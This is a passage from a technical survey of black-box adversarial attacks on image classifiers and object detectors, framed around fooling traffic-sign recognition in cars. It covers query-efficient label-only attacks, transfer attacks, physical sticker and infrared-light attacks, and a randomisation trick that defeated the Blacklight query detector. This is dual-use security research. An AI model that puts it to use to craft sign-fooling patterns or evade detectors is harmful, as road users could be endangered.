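Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services. With the same budget, DPAttack succeeded on 75 to 100 per cent of pictures, with a median of 21 to 23 queries. On Google's service, DPAttack succeeded on every picture and ADBA succeeded on 53 per cent. At the price Google charged Guo and colleagues, 21 queries would cost about three cents, though Guo and colleagues had the harder goal of removing the top three labels.

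These attacks change every pixel in the image, so their query counts don't apply to stickers on a road sign. If each drive past the sign takes 30 seconds, 50 queries would take only 25 minutes. But near the decision boundary, a change in the light could give the same sign different labels on two passes, and one wrong label can make a binary search discard the half of its range that contains the boundary.

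### Aiming for a particular label

Targeted attacks remain much harder. In RayS, the attacker starts from a fixed direction unrelated to the target class, and moving the image in that direction may never reach the class, however far it goes. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a direction reaches a randomly chosen target class. Directions taken from a picture of another class reached the target in 21 per cent of cases on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and in 0.5 per cent on ImageNet, which has a thousand. Directions taken from a picture of the target class reached it in 39 per cent of cases on CIFAR-10 and 10 per cent on ImageNet.

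GuidedRay therefore begins with a picture of the target, such as an 80 km/h sign. It adds noise to the picture, rotates it, crops it or changes its colours, and turns the difference from the clean picture into a pattern of raised and lowered values. It tests each pattern with a single query and discards it if the label isn't the target. In one CIFAR-10 test, a set of 200 varied patterns contained a usable one 98 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for 200 very similar patterns. GuidedRay then refines the usable pattern with RayS's flipping method.

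| Test (budget) | GuidedRay, 500 queries | GuidedRay, 5,000 queries | Best other attack, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (0.03) | 14.4% | 81.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (0.03) | 2.3% | 30.4% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet (0.2) | 17.1% | 40.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained (0.03) | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.3% |

On CIFAR-10, GuidedRay succeeded on 14.4 per cent of pictures at 500 queries, against 5.2 per cent for the best of the other attacks. Its lead grew from 9.2 percentage points to 11.5 at 5,000 queries. Using 30 pictures of the target class instead of one raised success on ImageNet to 77.4 per cent, and someone attacking a sign classifier could easily collect pictures of the target sign. But the ImageNet budget of 0.2 lets every pixel value change by 51 brightness steps, which is easy to see. GTSRB has 43 classes, more than CIFAR-10 and fewer than CIFAR-100, though many signs share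 a shape and differ only in the symbol, which may make the target easier to reach.

Other label-only attacks limit the number of pixels changed rather than the size of each change. They start from a picture the model already misclassifies and restore groups of pixels to their original values as long as the label stays wrong. Restoring large groups saves queries early on, but later it usually brings back the correct label. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a small reinforcement-learning program to choose the size and order of the groups during the attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack made the model predict the attacker's chosen label in 61 per cent of cases while changing at most 1 per cent of the values (about 30 out of 3,072), compared with 25 per cent of cases for an earlier method, SparseEvo. The changed pixels can be anywhere in the picture, so this is still some way from a sticker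 attack, where the changes have to be in one piece.

### When some queries cost more than others

The counts so far give every query equal weight, but some queries are more likely to get an attacker blocked. Salmani and colleagues give the example of someone trying to get a banned picture past a social network's filter. X allowed 2,400 posts a day but suspended accounts after roughly five to ten violations. In a normal label-only attack, the filter recognises the picture in about half the queries, so an account with a limit of ten violations would last for about 20 posts.

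Earlier "stealthy" attacks avoided these flagged queries almost completely, but they made about a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. An attacker would need about 10 accounts to make the flagged queries, but about 400 to stay within the daily limit on posts.

Salmani and colleagues minimise the total cost instead. Suppose a query costs 9 if the model gives the right label and 1 if it gives a wrong one. Ten steps of binary search then cost 50 on average. Their search tests a point a tenth of the way from the misread end of the remaining stretch, so on average only one query in ten costs 9. It needs about 21 queries to reach the same precision, but they cost only about 38 in total. They found that binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as their method when one kind of query costs a thousand times as much as the other.

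They also move the centre of the noise patterns away from the boundary, into the region of wrong labels, and give the rarer answers with the right label more weight in the direction estimate. With a cost ratio of 1,000 and the same total cost, the two changes roughly halved HopSkipJump's median distance from the original on the networks tested, for example from 23.72 to 12.28. With a ratio of 2 or 5, the gains were mostly small.

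If an attacker tests altered signs while driving, the riskier queries could be the ones where the model misreads the sign, because each misreading may make the car brake or speed up. Salmani and colleagues write that their framework is almost the same when misread signs, rather than correctly read ones, carry the higher penalty.

### Detectors: the box is there or it isn't

An object detector's equivalent of a label is the list of boxes above its confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, an attacker trying to hide a stop sign can't tell a confidence of 0.90 from one of 0.51. They can start with an image where the sign is covered, so the detector doesn't report it, and gradually restore the sign, stopping just before its box reappears.

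BlackCAtt, the method of Navaratnarajah and colleagues, uses both the label and the location given by the detector's bounding box. It covers parts of the picture to find the small set of pixels responsible for the detection, then adds noise only to those pixels. In one version, the noise is strongest at the most important points and fades smoothly around them.

The tests of BlackCAtt used everyday photographs with exactly one detected object, and allowed only changes below a fixed limit on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. On YOLOv11, two versions of BlackCAtt removed the detection in 28 and 33 per cent of the pictures, changed its label in 17 and 22 per cent, and added a false detection in 50 and 53 per cent. The corresponding figures for random noise around the edge of the bounding box were 10, 4 and 23 per cent. Faster R-CNN was the easiest to make report false objects,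 and the transformer-based detector RT-DETR was the most resistant.

More than 60 per cent of the sets of important pixels extended outside the bounding box. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues disturbed only the important pixels outside it, with one simple change and no refinement, YOLO lost the object in 3.3 per cent of cases, compared with 7.8 per cent for pixels inside the box. A sign's background may therefore matter to an attack as well as the sign itself. RT-DETR lost the object in 0.1 per cent of cases or fewer, whether the pixels were inside or outside the box.

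Finding the important pixels takes about 2,125 queries per picture, but the attacker can reuse those pixels for all three goals. BlackCAtt attacks only one set of important pixels, and a picture may contain several, which could explain many of its failures. Street scenes contain many objects, and a smaller test on 200 pictures with more than one detection gave similar results.

A search that stops at the boundary gives a result as fragile as that of a score-based hiding attack that has only just pushed the sign below the threshold. The attacker can push further in the same direction if the budget allows. In the linear example, the best pattern needs about 7/255 to close the gap of 2.5, so a budget of 8/255 leaves a margin of only 0.4. On a real model, the attacker can't tell how large the margin is from a single label. GRAPHITE, a label-only attack on physical signs, instead counts how many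 simulated views of the altered sign the model misclassifies.

### Detecting the attack from its queries

Label-only attacks send many nearly identical pictures, so a defender can look for them by storing past queries and comparing each new one with them. This is called stateful detection. Blacklight, for example, computes short codes, or hashes, from stretches of pixels and flags a query that shares too many codes with an earlier one. It should catch HopSkipJump easily, since in every round the attack sends a hundred copies of the same picture, each with a different faint noise pattern.

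Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight with its official ImageNet settings, including a threshold of 25 matches, and counted every detected attack as a failure. Blacklight detected HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA on every picture, after an average of 9, 5 and 2 queries respectively. It detected DPAttack on about three quarters of the pictures.

They then added random noise to DPAttack's pattern before each query, so that successive pictures no longer produced the same codes. Blacklight's detection rate fell to zero, and the attack succeeded on 41 to 43 per cent of pictures within 100 queries. An earlier randomised attack had the same success and detection rates but needed larger changes and far more queries. A defender could respond with codes that tolerate more noise, but these would also match more pictures that aren't part of an attack.

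A detector that looks for repeated pictures would probably raise false alarms in normal traffic, because a car that waits ten seconds at a junction records 300 frames of almost the same scene. It would also be unclear how the car should respond to an alarm. An online service can refuse to answer or close the account, but a car that stopped reading signs would cause the failure that the attacker wanted.

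Stateful detection also depends on the defender keeping the record of queries. Someone who owns the car's computer can disconnect it from the network, and may be able to erase its memory between queries or switch to a second unit. If they have copied the weights, they can run the model on their own machine without the detector. The defence is more useful where queries have to pass through the manufacturer's servers, for example if cars send pictures of unfamiliar signs there for a second classification. Even then, the attacker can spread the queries over several cars.

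## Attacks prepared on a surrogate model

A record of past queries is no help against an attacker who never sends any. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or another gradient attack on a surrogate model and then uses the finished picture on the target. If f_s is the surrogate and f_t the target, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

max L(f_s(x + δ), y), with |δ_k| ≤ ε for every pixel value k,

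and succeeds if f_t gives x + δ any label other than y. The target plays no part in the calculation, so the method also works against a stranger's car.

The surrogate can be a public model for the same task, but an attacker who can query the target in advance can train a surrogate that matches it more closely. Mahmood and Rathbun describe an early version of this, the local substitute model attack. The attacker has part of the target's training data, queries the target to label each picture, and trains a separate network on those labels. Labeling 10,000 pictures takes 10,000 queries, but the attacker makes them only once and can then compute any number of attacks offline. A later method, DaST, needs none of the original training data, because it trains a generator to produce pictures for the target to label.

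### Why an error carries over

*RobustBlack* (2024) lists linearity and the position of decision boundaries among the proposed explanations for why attacks transfer. According to the linear explanation, networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that raises one network's loss also raises the other's. In the linear example used for FGSM, suppose that the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's for a share q of the pixel values. A step computed on the surrogate then moves the target's gap between "stop" and "yield" by 2q − 1 times the largest possible amount. For the attack to succeed, 61 per cent of the signs must agree for the 64 × 64 picture and 93 per cent for the 32 × 32 one, as in the NES example. Zheng and colleagues likewise found in experiments that transfer attacks on ImageNet worked less well on smaller pictures.

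The other explanation is that networks trained on similar data learn similar decision boundaries. An image far past the surrogate's boundary is therefore probably past the target's too, but one just past it may not be. A Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0 is a poor choice for transfer because it stops at the surrogate's boundary. A larger κ pushes the image further past the boundary, which allows for differences between the two models.

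Zheng and colleagues also measured how much the perturbations that fool one model differ from those that fool another, which they call adversarial divergence. Pairs of models with low divergence had high transfer rates. The measure is close to a measure of transfer itself, but it could help an attacker choose surrogates that differ from each other.

Transfer often fails because the attack overfits the surrogate. Each extra step of PGD raises the surrogate's loss, but some of the increase comes from exploiting quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. Most methods for improving transfer try to keep the attack from relying on these quirks.

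### Momentum

MI-FGSM, by Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, keeps a running total of past gradients and uses the sign of the total:

g^(t+1) = μ · g^t + ∇L(x^t) / ‖∇L(x^t)‖₁,

x^(t+1) = x^t + α · sign(g^(t+1)).

Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values gives each step equal weight, and μ sets how much of the old total remains. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled derivatives for one pixel value are 3, 2 and −1 in the first three steps. Without momentum, the third step would lower the value. With momentum, the totals are 3, 5 and 4, so the value keeps rising despite one odd derivative from the surrogate.

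Two extensions measure the gradient somewhere other than the current picture. PI-FGSM looks a short way ahead along the previous gradient, and variance tuning (VT) also uses gradients from several random points nearby. The BlackboxBench leaderboard gives these success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Wide ResNet | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | PyramidNet | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
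| Plain small steps (I-FGSM) | 55.7% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 10.5% | 4.3% |
| Small steps from a random start (PGD) | 62.1% | 55.7% | 42.1% | 12.6% | 4.4% |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 60.0% | 54.4% | 42.7% | 12.3% | 4.4% |
| VT | 69.0% | 64.0% | 50.1% | 14.8% | 4.3% |
| PI-FGSM | 73.8% | 69.2% | 57.2% | 16.7% | 4.5% |

All five attacks also fooled a VGG-19 network on 97 to 99 per cent of pictures, so VGG-19 was probably the surrogate. PI-FGSM had the lowest success rate on VGG-19 and the highest on every other network, as one would expect if the other attacks overfit to the surrogate. Momentum alone helped about as much as starting from a random point. None of the methods made any difference against the adversarially trained network.

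Zheng and colleagues found that most transfer attacks nearly reached their best results after 50 steps and then levelled off, but momentum attacks did best at 10 steps and then got worse. The running total of past gradients had grown so large that new gradients could hardly change its direction. Taking smaller steps, or resetting the total to zero every few steps, brought the results after 50 steps close to or above those after 10.

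### Varied inputs, features and ensembles

An attacker can also change the picture before computing each gradient, so that the pattern doesn't depend on exactly how the surrogate processes the picture. DI²-FGSM randomly resizes the picture at half of the steps. SI-FGSM averages the gradients of five copies at different brightness levels, and Admix also blends in a little of three other pictures, which takes 15 gradients per step. TI-FGSM approximates an average over shifted copies by blurring a single gradient. These methods use the same idea as expectation over transformation, but here the variation stands in for an unknown model.

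Other attacks replace the loss on the final output with one on an intermediate layer. Early layers respond to edges and textures that most networks detect, while the last layers are more specific to one model. FIA, for example, minimises

Σ_j w_j · a_j(x′),

where a_j is the strength of feature j in a middle layer and w_j is its average effect on the correct class over 30 copies of the picture with random parts removed. If a feature that responds to octagonal outlines raises the "stop" logit in most copies, it has a large positive weight and the attack suppresses it.

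These attacks need a large perturbation budget to work well. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, FIA and similar methods beat the others by a wide margin at large budgets, but their performance dropped more than the others' at small ones. At a budget of 0.01, a competing method changed the label of a dam picture to "groyne", a similar structure, while FIA left the label unchanged. At 0.04, FIA shifted the model's attention away from the dam.

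An attacker with several surrogates can attack their average, most simply by averaging the logits, z = Σ_k w_k z^(k), and then computing the loss. Averaging the losses instead gives different results. Suppose there are only two classes, and the attack has pushed the stop–yield gap to −2 on one surrogate but only to 1 on another. Averaging the logits counts both gaps equally, while averaging the cross-entropy losses gives the surrogate that is already wrong about three times the weight in the gradient of the one that is still correct (0.88 against 0.27).

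The attacker can also make many surrogates from one. Adding random noise to the weights gives slightly different versions of the network. Another method, LGV, trains the network for ten more epochs at a high learning rate and saves versions of it along the way.

### Why a chosen label rarely transfers

An untargeted attack only has to leave the correct class, and models tend to agree on which changes do that. A targeted attack also has to enter one particular class, whose position relative to all the others differs more from model to model. The three-sign classifier shows what can happen:

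| | Stop | Yield | 80 km/h | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, clean picture | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | Stop |
| Surrogate, attacked picture | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 80 km/h |
| Target, attacked picture | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | Yield |

Almost all of the fall in the stop logit carries over from the surrogate to the target model, but less than half of the rise in the 80 km/h logit does, so the attack succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one.

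Cross-entropy loss makes this worse. Its derivative with respect to the target class's logit is p_t − 1, where p_t is the surrogate's probability for that class. For "80 km/h", the derivative goes from −0.97 at the start to −0.01 once the surrogate is 99 per cent sure, so the attack almost stops before it has built up a margin. With the loss −z_t, where z_t is the target logit, the derivative stays at −1.

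Zheng and colleagues used this loss for their targeted attacks on ImageNet, with twice the perturbation budget of their untargeted attacks (0.06 instead of 0.03) and generally more steps. Most of the targeted attacks still failed to produce the chosen label. Methods that retrain the surrogate considerably narrowed the gap in success rate between targeted and untargeted attacks. A hiding attack on a sign detector is like an untargeted attack because the detector doesn't have to output any particular other class, so hiding attacks should transfer more easily than appearing attacks.

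### Between architectures

An earlier study had found unexpectedly little transfer between vision transformers and other networks. Zheng and colleagues tested this with three networks from each of four families, two convolutional (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformer-based (ViT and Swin), which gave 144 pairs of surrogate and target. Attacks transferred well within each family, but the type of network was a poor predictor of transfer between families. Outside its own family, ResNet's transfer was highest with ConvNeXt, the other convolutional family, but transfer between ConvNeXt and Swin was also high, possibly because ConvNeXt borrows much of its design from transformers.

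How a network was trained mattered more. Attacks transferred very poorly between normally trained and adversarially trained networks, even when both had the same architecture. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks rely mostly on spatial frequencies that normal networks ignore, so a pattern designed for one kind has little effect on the other. A manufacturer that trains its model adversarially may therefore gain protection from attackers who download ordinary models, but an attacker could train the surrogate the same way.

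Far less is known about detectors, because BlackboxBench tests only image classifiers. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) provide the clearest result on signs. They designed a stop-sign poster to fool the one-stage detector YOLO v2, then tested it on the two-stage Faster R-CNN. The poster hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 85.9 per cent of video frames in the laboratory and 40.2 per cent outdoors. It had fooled YOLO v2 in 72.5 per cent of outdoor frames, so the outdoor success rate fell by almost half on transfer. This result covers only one poster and one pair of detectors, tested in one direction.

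### Using a surrogate to save queries

Query attacks generally succeed more often than transfer attacks but need many queries, as *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2024) notes. Hybrid attacks use surrogate models to reduce the number of queries. The simplest kind starts the query attack from a picture prepared on the surrogates, as Suya and colleagues did in an experiment with the Square Attack.

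Other attacks use the surrogate's gradient to guide the search. By the formula for NES, a surrogate gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.05 to the target's gradient is as good as an estimate from about 377 random directions, or 754 queries, for a 224 × 224 picture. The PRGF attack draws its random directions mostly from around the surrogate's gradient. BASES combines several surrogates and uses the target's answers only to adjust how much weight each surrogate gets. With five surrogates, it has to find five values instead of one for each of the picture's 150,528 pixel values.

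*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) proposes ECLIPSE, a targeted, score-based attack for real services. ECLIPSE makes more limited use of its surrogate. First, the saliency method Grad-CAM marks the areas of the picture that most influence the surrogate's prediction. The attacker then raises randomly chosen pixel values in those areas, one per query, and records how the target class's probability changes. ECLIPSE blurs these measurements over neighbouring pixels, takes a step in the resulting direction, and keeps the step if the probability rises. As the attack continues, it samples from a smaller, more important area. It stops when the target class's probability passes 0.5.

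Panebianco and colleagues attacked a ResNet classifier with 150 pictures of cats, aiming for "dog", and used a different type of network as the surrogate. They compared ECLIPSE with SimBA and the Square Attack in three tests:

| Attack | Lost less than 0.05 in probability after JPEG | Lost less than 0.3 after JPEG | Detector's AUC | Rated "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
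| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 89.3% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA with smooth patterns | 1.3% | 4.7% | 0.73 | 82.3% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 26.7% | 0.96 | 8.9% |

The JPEG test measured whether the attack survives image compression, which discards fine detail. Panebianco and colleagues report success in 89 per cent of cases for ECLIPSE and 27 per cent for the Square Attack, but those figures include every picture that lost less than 0.3. A picture that started just above 0.5 and lost 0.29 would end near 0.21 and might well be classified as a "cat" again. By their stricter count, 28 pictures survived for ECLIPSE and 23 for the Square Attack.

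Panebianco and colleagues trained a classifier to tell attacked pictures from clean ones by their wave patterns. An AUC of 0.5 means that it did no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. However, the classifier examined only finished pictures. ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries, most of which differ from each other by a single pixel value, and stateful detection looks for such similar queries. They acknowledge that an attacker would need several accounts.

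In the third test, 127 people rated pictures for signs of alteration, with half the perturbation budget of the other tests (0.05 instead of 0.1). ECLIPSE came second to SimBA with smooth patterns. People who had never heard of adversarial examples rated every kind of picture as more altered, including the clean ones, so the question made them suspicious. Panebianco and colleagues leave printed attacks to later work, and a sign seen through a camera would be a harder test than JPEG.

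Without the surrogate, ECLIPSE needed a median of 9,880 queries, so the surrogate saved only 18 per cent. Suya and colleagues' surrogates cut the Square Attack's average number of queries by 95 per cent. The setups differ, and so do the surrogates' roles. ECLIPSE's surrogate shows only where to search, while the surrogates in the other attack supply most of the perturbation. Blurring helped ECLIPSE more than the surrogate did. Without blurring, the median rose to 12,870 queries and only one picture in 150 survived compression.

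### All three kinds of attack in one benchmark

BlackboxBench breaks each attack into interchangeable parts, such as the starting point, the way it computes a direction and the test for accepting a step. Zheng and colleagues could therefore run 59 attacks with the same code, in more than 14,000 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their main ImageNet comparison used these settings:

| | Transfer | Score-based | Label-only |
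|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 30 | 16 | 13 |
| Query limit, any wrong label | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Query limit, chosen label | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pixel budget, any wrong label | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Pixel budget, chosen label | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Target model | Average of 17 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 |

For untargeted attacks, the transfer and query attacks had the same budget but were tested on different models. Each transfer attack's score is an average that includes adversarially trained networks, while the query attacks were tested only on ResNet-50, one of the easier networks to fool. Zheng and colleagues also averaged query counts over successful attacks only, so an attack that fails on difficult pictures can appear to need few queries.

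Score-based attacks that use a surrogate reached the highest success rates with the fewest queries. Their advantage almost disappears at the extremes of the budget:

| Score-based attack | Uses a surrogate | Success at 1/255 | Success at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| Square Attack | No | 31% | 100% |
| Parsimonious Attack | No | 27% | 100% |
| NES | No | 31% or less | 79% |

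Surrogates help most at perturbation limits between 1/255 and 32/255, and against defended models. At 1/255, even the best of these attacks caused errors on fewer than a third of the images, and at 32/255 almost any search finds an error. In targeted attacks on adversarially trained networks, MCG's success rate was only 10 to 15 per cent lower than on the undefended ResNet-50.

In Zheng and colleagues' tests of label-only attacks, RayS and a similar random search, SFA, had success rates above 70 per cent against every defence tested, while Sign-OPT often failed on every picture. The RayS result is hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' tests on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, where no attack produced a chosen label more than 6 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues allowed 20 times as many queries and used a different dataset, which may explain part of the difference.

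Other benchmark papers criticize how researchers test transfer attacks. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that some methods had not been properly or thoroughly evaluated. Brau, Pintor and colleagues, in *TransferBench* (2025), examine attacks that combine several surrogates with a few queries to the target. They argue that earlier tests were too optimistic because they ignored the choice of surrogates and left out robust targets. Their 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet vary the surrogates and the robustness of the targets. They also include attacks that send no queries, to check whether queries are needed.

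## Physical attacks on traffic signs at each level of access

An attacker who sends images directly to a model controls every pixel it reads, but one who alters a road sign controls only part of the scene, which the car's camera records differently in every frame. Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, list several problems with physical attacks. The printer can lose some colours, the attacker may place the sticker slightly out of position, and the light, viewing angle and background change as the car moves.

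At 200 metres, a sign may cover only 10 × 10 pixels, so the camera can't capture features much smaller than a tenth of the sign's width. The attacker can also alter only part of the sign, because one completely covered in stickers would look suspicious.

### Optimising over many views

Anish Athalye and colleagues proposed expectation over transformation (EoT), which most physical attacks now use in some form. The attacker simulates many views of the altered sign and looks for the change that works best on average:

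min over δ of E_{t∼T} [ L( f( t(x + M·δ) ), y* ) ].

Here x is a picture of the sign, δ is the change, and the mask M is 1 where the attacker may alter the sign and 0 elsewhere. Each t is a random transformation from a set T, such as rotating the sign and then changing the brightness. L measures how far the model f is from giving the attacker's target label y*. The attacker can't compute the expectation exactly, so they average over a sample of perhaps 100 views.

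The choice of loss matters more here than for a single picture. Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify a sign as "80 km/h" and compares two patterns in three views. The table shows the "80 km/h" logit minus the highest other logit.

| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Average lead | Average, with leads capped at 0.5 | Views fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 3.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.67 | −0.17 | 1 of 3 |
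| Pattern B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3 of 3 |

Pattern A has the higher average lead but fails in two of the three views. A cap on the lead, like κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack, stops one very good view from making up for several bad ones. The attacker can also measure the share of views in which the model gives the wanted label, which *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) calls the attack's transform-robustness.

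Their simulation varies the viewpoint, the light and the sharpness. Because a sign is flat, a 3 × 3 matrix can describe how it looks from any given distance and angle. To vary the light, they raise each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a random power γ, which darkens or brightens the picture. They also blur the pattern to imitate an unfocused camera and some of the printer's errors.

### Stickers designed with gradients

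Eykholt and colleagues used a white-box attack called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) on a stop sign in 2017. RP2 introduced the mask, which confines the changes to chosen areas of the sign. To find those areas, the attack first penalised the sum of the absolute changes, which pushed most of them to zero and left the areas where the sign was most sensitive. The researchers used the result to choose sticker shapes by hand, then computed the colours inside them. A further penalty kept the colours within the range a printer could reproduce. According to Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, RP2 combined simulated views with recorded real-world variation.

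The manual step makes RP2 slow to repeat for other signs. GRAPHITE chooses the shape automatically by adding the size of the mask to the objective:

min over δ and M of λ‖M‖₀ − E_{t∼T} [ 1 if f( t(x + M·δ) ) = y*, otherwise 0 ].

‖M‖₀ is the number of altered pixels, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the sticker small. Feng and colleagues prove that finding the best mask of a limited size is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their algorithms therefore look for a good mask, which may not be the best one.

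Their white-box version starts with a mask that covers the whole sign and runs PGD with EoT. It then estimates how much each small block of pixels contributes by multiplying the change at each pixel by the gradient there, the same linear approximation that underlies FGSM. It removes the blocks that contribute least, runs PGD again on the rest, and repeats this until the attack succeeds in fewer than 80 per cent of the simulated views.

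Feng and colleagues tested this on all 90 pairs of ten sign classes. The average transform-robustness was 77.5 per cent, with 8.8 per cent of the picture altered. The attack passed the 80 per cent mark on 84 pairs, altering an average of 6.4 per cent of the picture. These averages imply that the other six pairs had a robustness of only about 35 per cent, although the attack altered some 43 per cent of the picture, so the overall average describes neither group well.

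GRAPHITE was also compared with a standard patch attack, which tried a fixed square in five positions. The patch attack exceeded 80 per cent robustness on only four pairs and needed 100,000 runs of the model per pair, against about 40,500 for GRAPHITE. But on those four pairs, the square was more robust than GRAPHITE's attack (95 per cent).

### The same problem with only labels

An attacker who sees only labels can't rank the blocks this way. Removing one block from a successful attack almost never changes the label, so every block appears to contribute nothing. Feng and colleagues first tried to keep the white-box procedure and replace only PGD, using OPT, the ray search described earlier, or a search of their own:

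| Replacement for PGD | Pairs solved, of 90 | Robustness when solved | Queries | Picture altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT on a single view | 90 | 1.5% | 920,000 | 24% |
| OPT, counting only attacks that work in 80% of views | 81 | 80% | 1.96 million | 59% |
| Random search on the share of views fooled | 81 | 98% | 5,500 | 97% |

The errors that OPT found on a single view disappeared when the view changed. With EoT added, OPT stayed close to its starting image, the target sign, so the "30" was plainly visible on the stop sign. The random search was fast, but after one or two rounds it reached a region where the model misclassified nearly every view. Its gradient estimates were then all zero and could not be used to choose which blocks to remove.

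The label-only version of GRAPHITE therefore chooses the mask first and improves the colours afterwards. It starts with the target sign covering the whole victim sign, then removes blocks of it. To decide which blocks to remove, it takes out each one in turn and measures how far the transform-robustness falls. A binary search then finds how many of the least useful blocks it can remove at once. Finally, it tests the remaining blocks one at a time and removes a block if doing so improves the balance between mask size and robustness.

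The attack changes the colours only after this. It estimates the direction of change from random patterns inside the mask, much as NES does, but uses the share of fooled views in place of a probability. The labels from 100 views give a share between 0 and 100 per cent, which is about as informative as a probability rounded to two decimals but takes 100 queries to obtain.

It is also noisy if the attacker draws new views each time. If the true robustness is 78 per cent, the count from 100 random views is typically off by about four percentage points, which is more than most single blocks contribute.

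Feng and colleagues ran the attack on all 1,806 pairs of different GTSRB classes. On average, it altered 16.6 per cent of the picture, reached a transform-robustness of 77.8 per cent and took 126,000 queries. Triangular signs were hard to turn into round or octagonal ones, because the film doesn't fit on the triangle. For example, the attack meant to make a yield sign read as "stop" failed in every simulated view. When the pattern could extend beyond the sign's edge, the average transform-robustness over all pairs rose to 86.7 per cent.

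Ranking the blocks takes about half of the queries but is almost unnecessary. With a random order, the number of queries fell to 62,100, robustness fell by only 1.4 points, and the stickers grew slightly.

In the same study, GRAPHITE succeeded on 92.2 per cent of the pairs with an average of only 566 queries when it used a random order and a single view instead of 100. But Feng and colleagues counted any robustness above zero as a success, so a pattern that worked in one view out of 100 qualified. The average robustness across all pairs was 19.9 per cent. Using a single view is close to a digital attack, which has to work on only one picture. Making the pattern work in nearly four views out of five took over 200 times as many queries.

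At 20 queries a second, 126,000 queries take 1 hour 45 minutes. If each query required a 30-second drive past the sign, they would take about 44 days.

### From simulated views to a real sign

Feng and colleagues printed stickers for three targets and photographed a real stop sign from 14 positions, outdoors and in two kinds of indoor light. They took 210 pictures per target.

| Target label | Simulated views | Indoors, lights off | Indoors, lights on | Outdoors | All pictures |
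|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 86% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 100% | 201 of 210 |
| Pedestrians | 79% | 97.1% | 85.7% | 100% | 198 of 210 |
| Turn left ahead | 80% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0% | 78 of 210 |

Their main results cover the first two targets. The attack on the third failed mainly because the simulation didn't model how the colour blue changes. It varied the light by raising brightness values to a power, which changes every value except 0 and 1. Pure blue has red and green values of 0 and a blue value of 1, so it looked the same in every simulated light. On the real sign, sunlight and the printer changed it a great deal. When the researchers darkened the outdoor photographs on a computer, success rose from 0 to 52.9 per cent. An attack can therefore score 80 per cent under EoT and fail completely outdoors if the simulation leaves out one important effect.

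In videos from a car driving towards the sign, the speed limit sticker worked in 97.5 per cent of the frames the researchers examined and the pedestrian sticker in 82.1 per cent. These results are for the classifier. An ordinary YOLOv3 detector found and cropped the stop sign, and the researchers cropped some distant frames by hand when the detector missed it. In the photographs, the camera was at most 12 metres away, a distance that a car at 30 miles per hour covers in less than a second.

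### A defence against patches

PatchGuard is a defence with a mathematical guarantee against a single patch of limited size. Each internal feature of its network depends on only a small region of the picture, so a patch can affect only a few features and has to make them unusually large to change the label. PatchGuard looks for these large values and masks them.

GRAPHITE can scatter its changes over the picture, so they can affect many features at once. Feng and colleagues used it to attack PatchGuard on 50 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pairs, with access only to PatchGuard's labels. The average transform-robustness was 72.5 per cent, with about 16 per cent of each picture altered and 153,400 queries. In one example, altering ten pixels changed the label from dog to cat.

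PatchGuard's guarantee never covered scattered changes, so this doesn't disprove it. But a manufacturer who relies on the guarantee has to assume that attackers will use only one sticker. The test used small pictures of animals and vehicles, with milder simulated views than those used for the signs, so the figures may not apply on the road.

### Invisible light and output probabilities

Zimmer and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the classifier's probabilities. Their attack uses near-infrared light, which people can't see. Many car cameras record it because a filter that blocks it would also make the camera worse at night. The sign looks normal to a driver, but the camera records a pattern of lit and unlit blocks.

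The optimisation problem is simpler than GRAPHITE's because the attacker doesn't choose any colours. The attacker divides the sign into a grid and decides only which blocks the light should miss. A formula fitted to measurements predicts how the light changes the red, green and blue values at a given level of daylight. The loss is the difference between the probability of the target class and the highest probability of any other class, averaged over simulated views.

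The attacker minimises it with a random search like the Square Attack's, replacing some of the blocks at each step and fewer as the search goes on.

| Simulated attack in near-darkness | GTSRB classifier | LISA classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Any speed limit read as the lowest one | 96.1%, 128 queries | 100%, 16 queries |
| Any speed limit read as the highest one | 99.9%, 28 queries | 100%, 31 queries |
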